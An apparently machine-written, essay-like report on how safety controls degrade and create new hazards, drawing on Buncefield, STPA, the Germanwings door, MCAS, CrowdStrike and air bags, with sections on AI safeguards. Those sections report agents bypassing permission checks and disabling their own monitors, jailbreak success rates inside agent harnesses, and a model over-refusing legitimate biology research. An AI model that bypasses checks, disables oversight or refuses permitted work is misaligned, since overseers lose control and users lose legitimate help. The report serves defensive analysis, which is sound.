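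A good test procedure therefore ends with restoring the control to service, which Lundteigen and Rausand list as a separate step in *Testing and Maintenance*. A second person can check that step, but it is better to design the control so that the mistake is impossible. The manufacturer did this after the explosion by adding a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

Known failures also add to the average. A neighbouring tank had operated without a working switch of this kind for at least nine months. Nine months without protection in ten years adds 0.075, over eight times the contribution from hidden faults in the earlier example. An assessor who checks only the test interval would miss this downtime.

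### Slow changes in how people work

Both controls at Buncefield failed in a poorly run depot. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in a week. They relied on the gauge alarms to control routine filling, and when storage was tight they sometimes let the fuel rise past the highest alarm level.

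Changes like these can reduce protection even when the equipment stays the same. Suppose a tank's high-level switch has to prevent an overflow once every ten years. With yearly tests and a probability of failure on demand of 0.0088, the tank overflows about once in 1,140 years. If busy staff start filling the tank so high that the switch has to stop an overflow every week, a hidden failure will cause an overflow within days. Overflows then happen as often as the switch fails, about once every 57 years.

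Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives the best-known explanation of this kind of drift. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both keep trying small changes, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last. Over time, the organisation moves towards the limit of safe operation, often without anyone knowing where that limit is.

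Backup controls can make this drift harder to notice. If one of three controls stops working, the other two still prevent an accident, so nobody notices the failure. Each department can then judge its own shortcut safe because it assumes the other departments' controls work. Rasmussen traces this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where different people, at different times, made decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking that together created the conditions for the accident.

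Rasmussen relies largely on accident investigations, which is a weakness because investigators would probably find cost pressure and shortcuts at many companies that never had a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model that reproduces the drift, but the model is based on his account, so it shows only that the account is consistent. Still, an assessor doesn't need to accept the whole theory to check whether workload, throughput and the number of disabled controls have risen.

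The usual remedy is management of change, which means reviewing every modification before it takes effect. The depot's safety report required such a review when the depot replaced the tank's switch in July 2004, but nobody carried one out. According to the Competent Authority, a review would typically have covered the advantages and disadvantages of the new switch and any changes needed in procedures such as testing. A reviewer who asked how to test the switch and return it to service might well have learned what the padlock was for.

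Companies find it harder to review a gradual rise in throughput than a new switch, because nobody submits a form for a gradual change. They can set thresholds in advance that trigger a review, such as a 10 per cent rise in throughput. Rasmussen has more confidence in showing people where the limits of safe operation are than in wider safety margins or campaigns. He expects people to use up the wider margins, and campaigns work only while they continue.

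Hauge and Øien recommend that staff keep a daily record of disabled controls, that other tools be used to track problems that develop over months, and that the company verify performance every year. These checks have to look at what people do. Independent auditors at Buncefield checked whether a management system existed but did not establish whether anyone used it.

### What changes in an AI safeguard

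Companies often change AI models, and one common way is to fine-tune a finished model on examples from their own field. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of the problem.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined five families of models trained further on medical material. Safety fell in three families and rose in one, and in the fifth the effect depended on the model's size. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical version is either as safe as the original or less safe.

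Fine-tuned models often still recognise harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) measured a model's internal signals before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had shifted towards compliance. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern. A probe that reads those signals might therefore keep working after refusals weaken, but it would need recalibrating. The second paper cites a related experiment in which a probe still largely ranked requests correctly after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but its alarm threshold no longer worked. For example, if the scores of harmful requests fell from 0.8 to 0.4, they might still be higher than those of harmless requests, but an alarm set at 0.5 would miss them.

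The loss of safety after fine-tuning is hard to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one safety benchmark and more on another. Fraser and colleagues also found that results differed surprisingly widely after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A developer should repeat the fine-tuning and the tests several times, on more than one benchmark, before deciding that safety has changed.

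Further training may not fully repair the damage either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a damaged model whose answer to one prompt scored 95 for misalignment. After more training on harmless material, its answer to the same prompt still scored 55. A single example can't show how complete such repairs usually are.

New versions from the original developer can also behave differently. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way about once in 4 million comparisons. The extra refusals affected legitimate research without improving the detection of harmful requests.

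Other developers' updates have changed refusals in different directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than the versions before them, while a newer Qwen model refused more. But *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found behaviour fairly stable within model families. On one set of prompts, over-refusal rose from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent between two generations of Llama, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12 per cent. The paper concludes that one version represents its family reasonably well. That may be true of the average on general prompts, but a biologist upgrading from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could not have relied on it.

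### New tools on the same model

A company can weaken a safeguard without changing the model. In chemistry and biology, developers often put a model inside an agent harness, software that gives it instructions and scientific tools and lets it work in several steps. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, alone and inside five such harnesses. They tried each request three times and counted it if any answer was harmful.

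Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2 per cent of the direct requests. The share rose to 20, 24 and 72 per cent in three of the five harnesses but barely changed in the other two. GPT-6-Luna's share did not rise in any of them. But its protection also fell when Lee and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the model's replies.

| Model | Adaptive attack succeeded, model alone | Adaptive attack succeeded, range across five harnesses |
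|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per configuration and used one model, GPT-5.5, for all the judging, so small differences are unreliable. They also don't know which part of each harness caused the change. But the rise for GPT-5.5, from 1 of 50 requests to at least 19, is too large for chance to explain. Test results for a bare model are therefore poor evidence about a product built on it.

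An agent that remembers earlier work can change even when nobody releases an update. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, succeeds at its task and saves the trick as a reusable skill. It may then use that skill in jobs where nobody would have approved it. Testing a fresh copy can't detect skills the agent saved while working, so testers also need to examine copies that have been working for weeks.

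### When the judge changes

Most large safety tests use another AI model to judge the answers, so a change in the scores may come from the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an older experiment on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the ranking. A company that switched judges between two releases could therefore report a large improvement or decline even if safety had not changed.

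*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of answers by hand. The judge then scores these answers at regular intervals, alongside new ones. The fixed answers stay the same, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge must have changed. The method detected a switch to another version of the judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the switch to the product. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions instead, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

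The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test after every new score. In Li's experiment, this raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each call an agent makes adds another chance of a false block. Li uses a statistical method that limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often someone checks.

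Li tested the method on scores for general quality, so it may work less well for safety, where serious failures are rare. Fixed answers also can't reveal every problem with a judge, because an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the tested model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that AI judges of adversarial tests perform only slightly better than chance on average, partly because a judge checked on one model's answers may do worse on another's. People should therefore score a fresh sample of answers after each major update, in addition to the fixed set.

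### Why a constant failure rate doesn't fit

The formula λτ/2 depends on a constant failure rate, which is a reasonable assumption for valves that fail at random but not for an AI safeguard under attack. Suppose a filter misses 0.1 per cent of harmful requests until somebody publishes a new attack on day 100, then misses 60 per cent for the rest of the year. Its average miss rate for the year is about 44 per cent. A test in January would have shown a rate of 0.1 per cent and a test in December 60 per cent, and neither would have helped much in predicting the next year's rate.

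A repair is also less likely to restore full protection against attackers than against wear. A new valve works as well as the old one did at first, and rust does not adapt to the replacement. When a company blocks an attack, the attackers still know why the attack worked and can try variations.

A more useful measure is how long each attack works before the company blocks it. If people find four attacks a year and the company takes 45 days to notice and block each one, attackers can get past the control for up to half of the year. If it takes three days, they can do so for about 3 per cent of the year. The company has much more control over this delay than over the number of attacks, which may rise quickly when a model becomes more valuable to misuse.

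But the proof-test formula works well for a safeguard that has stopped running. Suppose a software fault silently switches off a filter twice a year. With monthly checks, each outage lasts about 15 days on average, so the filter is off for about 8 per cent of the year. With hourly checks, it is off for about one hour a year. Even a filter that handles thousands of requests an hour needs these checks, because a harmful answer may leave no visible sign that the filter is off, whereas an overflowing tank eventually reveals a broken switch.

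### A retesting schedule

A single proof test can show whether a valve still works, but a company needs several tests for an AI safeguard because each finds a different kind of change. The intervals below are suggestions, and a company should shorten them where misuse could do more harm.

| Check | What it can find | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of requests | Behaviour that has changed since an earlier version | Before every release; daily if another company runs the model |
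| Expert attack | New weaknesses | Every few months and after major changes |
| Test requests in live traffic | Safeguards that are off or wrongly configured | Every hour |
| Answers already scored by people | A judge that has changed | Throughout any automated scoring |

The fixed set, which programmers call a regression test, should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it detects changes like the one in Opus 4.7. Testers should compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it. If a company accepts a loss of one percentage point per release, a filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests could fall to 83 per cent after 12 releases without failing a test. Gong and colleagues consider it an open question whether protection survives a long series of different updates, which is another reason to include the original in the comparison.

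Like the older over-refusal sets, a fixed set becomes less informative once developers know it, and it can't contain attacks that nobody has invented yet. Experts therefore have to attack the system again, and their successful attacks should be added to the fixed set. Some of the experts should be new each time, because a team that has spent months on a system may break the next version faster even if the safeguards have improved.

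Test requests in live traffic must be unannounced and take the same route as a real user's request, through an ordinary account with ordinary settings. They could reveal a monitor that an engineer forgot to switch back on, or one that an AI agent has disabled, as OpenAI's agents did. Testers also need to avoid the mistake made at Buncefield, where a test itself left a gap in protection. This could happen if they exempt an account from a filter during a test and forget to remove the exemption.

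Finally, the company should write down which events make earlier results invalid. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software coordinating them change. For a complete product, the list should also include:

- any fine-tuning, or a change to a filter or its threshold;
- new languages, groups of users or kinds of work;
- a new judge, or new instructions for the old one;
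- a published attack that works on a similar system.

After one of these events, the safety case can't rely on the old result until someone repeats the relevant tests. A small change may require rerunning only the fixed set, which can take minutes, but if a chemistry agent gains a tool for ordering materials, the expert attackers should test the control again. Results also need an expiry date, because attackers can learn something new without publishing it.

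## Finding new hazards before a control is put into use

Retesting shows whether a control still protects people, but one that works as intended can also hurt someone. A fence around an industrial robot keeps workers away from the moving arm, but it can also lock a worker inside with the robot. Designers who don't look for such hazards before the control is in use will probably learn about them from accidents. Changes also cost much less before the control is built.

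### Five ways a control can cause harm

Most of the hazards that controls create arise in one of five ways.

| How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|
| The control acts when it should not | An anti-theft device disables a car because a ferry is moving it |
| It harms someone while acting as designed | An air bag injures the person it protects |
| One of its own parts fails | A relief valve sticks open and releases gas |
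| It blocks another control or an escape | An interlock stops pilots from using a brake they need |
| It moves the risk to someone else | A relief pipe saves a tank by venting steam onto a walkway |

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with a device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stopped running until tow trucks had removed the cars.

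The interlock in the table controls thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after it lands. Using them in flight is dangerous, so software blocks them until sensors detect that the aircraft is on the ground. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid on the water and the software did not register the landing. The pilots couldn't use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, the software also kept the reversers shut after a soft landing in a crosswind. The pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. This drove the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment.

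A hazard can belong in more than one row. The interlock, for example, acted when it shouldn't have and so blocked the pilots' means of stopping. The rows are prompts for a search, so it matters little where an assessor records a hazard. Designers probably overlook shifted risks most easily, because the people who will bear them rarely take part in design discussions.

### Repeating the risk assessment

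After adding a protective measure, designers should repeat every stage of the risk assessment, according to clause 9 of ISO/TR 14121-2, a technical report with practical guidance on applying ISO 12100. The table applies the clause's six checks to a hypothetical robot fence.

| Check | Robot fence |
|---|---|
| Have the limits of the machine changed? | It takes up more floor, and everyone enters through one gate |
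| Are there new hazards or hazardous situations? | A worker can be locked inside |
| Have any existing risks increased? | Forklifts now share a narrower aisle with pedestrians |
| Does the measure reduce risk enough? | The robot could still throw a part over the fence |
| Does the machine need further measures? | A release handle inside the gate, and a higher fence |
| Has the designer met the goals for reducing risk? | Not yet |

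The release handle and the higher fence are new measures, so the designer repeats the six checks. Each time, the designer should also consider how reliable and easy to use the measure is, whether people can defeat it, and whether users can maintain it.

A new hazard can score about as high as the old one under one of the technical report's scoring methods. The method adds scores for how often people are exposed (2 to 5), how likely a hazardous event is (1 to 5) and how hard the harm is to avoid (1, 3 or 5). Suppose a worker passes the unfenced robot every hour (5), an accident is possible (3) and the worker might be able to jump clear (3), for a total of 11. Once the fence is up, a cleaner spends half an hour inside every week (4), a colleague could start the robot by mistake (3) and the cleaner has no way out (5), for a total of 12. A handle that opens the gate and stops the robot could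 cut the avoidance score to 1 and the total to 8.

These scores are rough rankings, so the difference between 11 and 12 means little. The fence protects everyone who walks past, but it exposes the cleaner to a serious risk that didn't exist before.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Clause 9 tells designers to look for new hazards but not how to find them. Elsewhere, the technical report describes two kinds of search. A top-down search starts from a checklist of injuries, such as crushing or hearing loss, and works back to their causes. An inexperienced team may rely too much on the checklist, which can be incomplete. A bottom-up search starts from the hazards and covers everything that could go wrong with each. It can be more thorough but may take far too long.

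System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a top-down method for systems in which software and people make many of the decisions. Leveson and Thomas explain it in four steps.

1. State the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission. Then list the hazards, which in this method are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard, whereas a brake failure is only one possible cause of it.
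2. Draw the control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs some model of the process, such as "the aircraft has landed", and that model can be wrong.
3. For each command, ask when it could cause a hazard if it is absent, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too briefly.
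4. Work out how each of these could happen, for example through a false sensor reading. Also ask why the process might not carry out a correct command.

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes. It would be dangerous if the brakes didn't operate after landing, operated during a normal take-off, started too late after touchdown, or released before the aircraft had slowed to taxiing speed. The question of whether giving a command is dangerous also covers braking by the wrong amount, such as braking harder on one side, which makes the aircraft turn.

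Every answer has to include the circumstances, because nobody would build a command into the system if it were always dangerous. Braking, for example, is dangerous during take-off but necessary after landing. The designer then turns each answer into a requirement, such as "the automatic brakes must not operate during a normal take-off". Analysts should keep a dangerous command on the list even if a backup exists, because in the worst case the backup fails too.

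In the older method, failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists the parts of a system, asks how each can fail and traces what would happen next. For the wheel brakes, the list might include a leaking hydraulic line and a stuck valve. This works well for parts with well-documented failure records, which the engineer can use to calculate how often the system will fail. STPA does not produce such figures. But failure mode analysis tends to miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified, such as the one on the wet runway.

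Leveson and Thomas write that, in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting STPA, and their handbook supports this claim mainly by citing presentations at workshops devoted to the method. It is easier to accept that STPA finds different hazards, because it starts from different questions than the older methods do. For an important control, it makes sense to use both STPA and an older method.

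### The cockpit door

The reinforced cockpit door contributed to a disaster even though no part of it failed. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, an American advisory group of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants wanted stronger doors at once after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group judged the doors' safety risks to be small compared with the danger of an intruder in the cockpit. New international rules required doors that could withstand gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry.

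On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer for requesting entry sounded at 9:34:31, and someone began knocking on the door a minute later. The aircraft hit the ground in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board. BEA found no technical fault that could have contributed and concluded that the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

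The lock had a keypad in the cabin and a switch in the cockpit. Entering the normal code sounded a buzzer, and the pilots could then unlock the door. If they didn't respond, a crew member could enter an emergency code, which sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. The emergency code was meant for cases where the pilots had lost consciousness. At any time, a pilot could move the switch to LOCK, which overrode both codes and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Selecting LOCK again restarted the five minutes.

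An STPA of this door starts with the losses, which are deaths and the destruction of the aircraft. An analyst who works from these losses should identify two hazards. One is an attacker in the cockpit, which might be the only hazard a security team names. The other is that nobody at the controls is both able and willing to fly safely.

The control loop has two controllers. The pilot inside commands the lock and gets feedback from the buzzer, the intercom and cameras that show who is outside. The lock's electronic control unit determines only whether the door opens after an emergency code, based only on the pilot's switch. The table applies the four questions to the command "keep the door locked".

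| Question | When it could cause harm | What the design did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | An attacker has forced the crew to reveal the code | The pilot inside can select LOCK |
| Given | The pilot inside is unconscious | The emergency code opens the door if nobody responds |
| Given | The pilot inside is trying to crash the aircraft | Nothing |
| Mistimed | The door locks after an attacker has followed a pilot in | It locks as soon as it closes, and cameras show who is outside |
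| Held too long | The pilot selects LOCK during a disturbance, then faints | The keypad works again after five minutes |
| Held too briefly | The five minutes end while an attacker is still at the keypad | The pilot can select LOCK again |

Asking when it would be dangerous to give a command reveals the Germanwings hazard. The fourth step of the method explains why the design couldn't prevent it. If the pilot is unconscious, the switch doesn't move and the door opens, as it should. If an attacker has the code, the pilot selects LOCK and the door correctly stays shut. But a pilot who wants to crash the aircraft also selects LOCK, and the control unit receives the same signal as it would during an attack.

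A failure mode analysis would have covered a stuck latch or a loss of power, which unlocked this door but left it closed. It would not have found the lockout, because the lockout happened without any part breaking.

There was evidence for that row of the table at the time, although it is easier to fill in with hindsight. In 1999, a relief co-pilot alone in the cockpit of an EgyptAir flight put the aircraft into a dive. The captain got back in and tried to pull up, but the aircraft crashed, killing 217 people. In November 2013, an LAM Mozambique Airlines captain was alone in the cockpit when lower altitudes were repeatedly selected on the autopilot. The cockpit recorder picked up knocking and calls from outside the door before the crash, which killed 33 people. Regulators had refined the door rules to cover fainting pilots, sudden loss of cabin pressure and faulty locks, but BEA found that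 they had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit.

### What changed after Germanwings

A US rule already dealt with part of the problem. Two days after the crash, the Los Angeles Times' *How do you open a cockpit door from the outside?* (2015) reported that if a pilot stepped out, another qualified crew member had to lock the door and stay in the cockpit until the pilot returned. That person could be a flight attendant. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had no such requirement, according to Euronews (2015).

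BEA considered three designs to prevent someone in the cockpit from locking a pilot out: a fingerprint reader, a key that the departing pilot carries, and a reinforced door behind the toilet so that pilots never need to leave the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit, and it considered attacks from the cabin the greater threat.

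An earlier incident on its list supports BEA's caution. In 2012, a JetBlue captain became incoherent, left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code. The first officer asked passengers to restrain him and landed safely with an off-duty captain's help. A fingerprint reader that always admitted pilots could have let the captain back in.

Europe changed the procedure instead. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or taking equivalent measures. BEA thought that a trained flight attendant could open the door, and that having another person there might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. But it noted that pilots had caused crashes with a colleague beside them, and that the rule might create a security risk by letting an extra person into the cockpit.

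In July 2015, a European task force kept the recommendation to have two people in the cockpit and asked for a review after a year. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) describes an online survey about how effective the recommendation had been. In July 2016, EASA relaxed its advice, letting airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The airline SWISS later dropped the rule, along with other airlines in the Lufthansa group. SWISS had concluded from a safety review that the rule "does not enhance flight safety", according to 50SkyShades' *swiss two persons in the cockpit rule to be abolished*.

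EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) again recommends keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. The recommendation is not mandatory, and national authorities may accept an equally safe alternative. EASA's main reason is now to prevent an aircraft from flying on with nobody in control after a lone pilot becomes incapacitated, and it lists a 2024 Lufthansa incident among several involving a lone pilot. It also reports that countries where the rule is mandatory, including the United States, China and Japan, have not found that it creates risks greater than that of a lockout.

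The new advice addresses the hazards of using a second person as a control. A flight attendant in the cockpit could bump a switch, distract the pilot or be away from the cabin during a fire. Airlines should therefore train this person, keep them out of the pilots' seats, limit how long the door stays open and plan for the cabin work they leave behind. They shouldn't send the senior attendant, who may have to lead the cabin crew in an emergency. The recommendation doesn't apply to flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

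A one-year review could show whether the rule had disrupted cabin work, but a year was too short to tell much about whether it saved lives. Suppose that, without the rule, lockouts would cause a crash once every five years on average. Even if the rule did nothing, the chance of a year without such a crash would be 82 per cent (e^−0.2). The decisions to relax and restore the rule therefore had to be based mostly on judgement about rare events, along with experience of the rule's side effects.

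### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the cockpit lock, the flight-control function MCAS caused harm because one of its inputs was wrong. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve handling when the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In those conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Two of the four STPA questions lead to this hazard, because the nose-down command was dangerous if given when the nose wasn't too high or if it kept returning after the pilots had corrected it.

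Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated a false sensor reading. In the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots faced several alarms at once. The simulator test therefore made the pilots' task look easier than it was.

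The US aviation regulator required changes before the aircraft could return to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations, while the other two changes limit the harm if one still happens.

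### CrowdStrike and the outages of November 2026

Security software needs frequent updates to recognise new attacks, and any update can disable the computers the software protects. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

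CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to new detection rules that required 21 pieces of information when the program applying them supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory it wasn't supposed to. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error made Windows stop the whole computer to prevent further damage. Many computers loaded the same file when they restarted and crashed again, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

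In this case, two controls interacted badly. CrowdStrike's program was supposed to stop attackers, and Windows was supposed to stop faulty software from corrupting data. Anyone asking when the command "install these rules" would be harmful should have identified the case where the file is faulty and every computer installs it at once. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs and now releases such updates in stages.

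Several outages in November 2026 raised similar concerns about hurried repairs. After AI tools helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, officials urged organisations to install fixes. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption. The NSA said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance, which is consistent with Clayton's account. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who blamed the patching.

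The other outages that month provide weaker evidence about rushed security fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

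Former security officials warned that pressure to repair flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Clayton told Americans to expect more outages as companies and agencies upgraded old systems, though he considered the upgrades necessary (summarised in Slashdot, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades*).

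Waiting also carries risk. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to study security patches and identify the weaknesses the patches fix. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the risk for people who haven't installed it yet, even though it protects those who have.

A simple calculation shows when a staged release is worth the delay. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, one patch in 200 disables every computer that installs it, and attackers break into 0.02 per cent of unpatched computers each day. Installing the patch everywhere at once disables 50 computers on average. If the company tries it on 100 computers for a day first, and any fault always appears within that day, the average falls to 0.5 computers. The other 9,900 computers stay unpatched for that day, which adds about two break-ins. The delay is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than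 about 25 times as harmful as a disabled computer. But if attackers break into 2 per cent of unpatched computers a day, the delay adds about 198 break-ins, and the company should usually patch everything immediately.

### Shutting down an AI agent midway through a task

Automatic shutdown is an AI safeguard, but it can cause damage if it stops a task at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It pauses the backups, opens a temporary gap in the firewall, copies the records and deletes the originals in batches. A separate monitor can shut the agent down if its behaviour looks dangerous. The losses to prevent include stolen records, lost records and a long service outage.

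| Question about "shut down the agent" | When it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent starts sending records to an outsider and the monitor does nothing |
| Given | The agent is working properly, and half the records are in each database |
| Mistimed | The shutdown comes after the records have left, or just before the agent closes the firewall gap |
| Held too long | Nobody restarts the agent or resumes the backups over a weekend |
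| Held too briefly | The agent restarts automatically with the same instructions and repeats the dangerous action |

A test of the monitor's accuracy would cover the first row and false activations in the second, but miss most of the others. Even a correct shutdown could leave the firewall open. A saw is usually safest when it isn't moving, but a half-finished computer task may be more dangerous than one that was finished or never started.

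The answers lead to several requirements. The agent should keep the old records until someone has checked the new copy. The firewall gap should close automatically after a set time, whether or not the agent is running. The monitor should immediately remove the agent's access to anything that could cause lasting harm. A separate, simple program could then undo the unfinished steps. The person responsible should receive a list of what the agent changed and what remains open. Any restart should require that person's approval.

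The designer also has to decide what happens if the monitor stops responding, just as the designers of the cockpit lock had to decide what a power failure would do. If the agent stops whenever it loses contact with the monitor, every network fault causes a false activation. If it carries on, a network fault removes the protection, and the agent could also remove it by disabling its own monitoring. Stopping is probably the better choice for this task, provided the clean-up program doesn't depend on the same network.

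This part of the method transfers well to AI, and developers can test software in ways that airlines can't test an aircraft door. They can run the task in a copy of the company's systems, shut the agent down after each of 200 steps and inspect what it leaves behind. But the agent may choose different steps next time, so 200 clean shutdowns on one route through the task don't show that shutdown is safe on other routes. Training can also change how a model behaves around its safeguards, and a diagram of commands and feedback won't show that change by itself.

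### What this kind of analysis cannot find

An analysis using Leveson and Thomas's four categories of dangerous command can still miss hazards. They call the categories provably complete, but people still have to think of the circumstances in which each command could be dangerous. The team also chooses at the start which losses to consider. If it doesn't count a lost weekend of customer service as a loss, it has no reason to ask how long an AI agent stays off. ISO/TR 14121-2 recommends including people who have operated and maintained the machine. For a cockpit door, that should mean cabin crew as well as pilots and security experts, and for an AI agent, whoever has to clean up after a failed job.

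The control diagram shows commands and information but usually not where things are. It may show that a valve gets its power from a cable without showing that the cable runs past the most likely place for a fire. Engineers need floor plans, site visits and fire models to find such hazards.

The method can also miss the specific fault that causes an accident. An analyst could have recognized the danger of a faulty CrowdStrike update without noticing that one program expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20. Finding that mismatch required testing the code. The analysis would still have been useful because it could have shown the need to release updates in stages, which limits the damage from undiscovered faults.

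STPA uses the worst case and doesn't estimate its likelihood. In 2001, an STPA analysis could have listed both an intruder and a suicidal pilot, but the advisory group would still have had to decide which was the greater danger. Even after the Germanwings crash, BEA chose to leave the door as it was. An earlier analysis might have led more airlines to put a second person in the cockpit before 2015, but it couldn't have shown how many lives that would save.

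## Measuring the harm a control does in use

Designers can foresee a hazard and still misjudge how much harm it will do. In the 1970s, laboratory tests showed that an inflating air bag could injure a child who was too close to it. In 1980, NHTSA weighed that danger against the likely benefits and concluded that air bags would, on balance, protect small children well. NHTSA analyst Kahane (2006) describes how real crashes proved this wrong in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*. NHTSA was still promising "excellent supplemental protection" for most children in a May 1995 press release, but five months later it began a campaign to get children out of the front seat.

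### How the total hid the deaths of children

NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* estimates that air bags had saved 1,664 people in the United States by November 1996, 1,500 of them drivers and 164 passengers. Investigators had also found 31 crashes in which the passenger air bag killed a child. Air bags had killed 19 drivers and one adult passenger as well, so they had saved about 33 people for each person they killed. On the passenger side, they had saved only about five people for each one killed, and the people saved there were mostly teenagers and adults.

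The number of children killed by passenger air bags rose from one in 1993 to five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 by mid-November 1996, partly because more cars had the air bags each year. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, expected nearly 22 million such vehicles on US roads by the end of 1996 and another 13 million each year after that. NHTSA calculated that if every car and light truck had passenger air bags of the current design and nothing else changed, the air bags would save 714 teenagers and adults a year and kill 128 children. The net total of 586 lives saved does not show the children's deaths.

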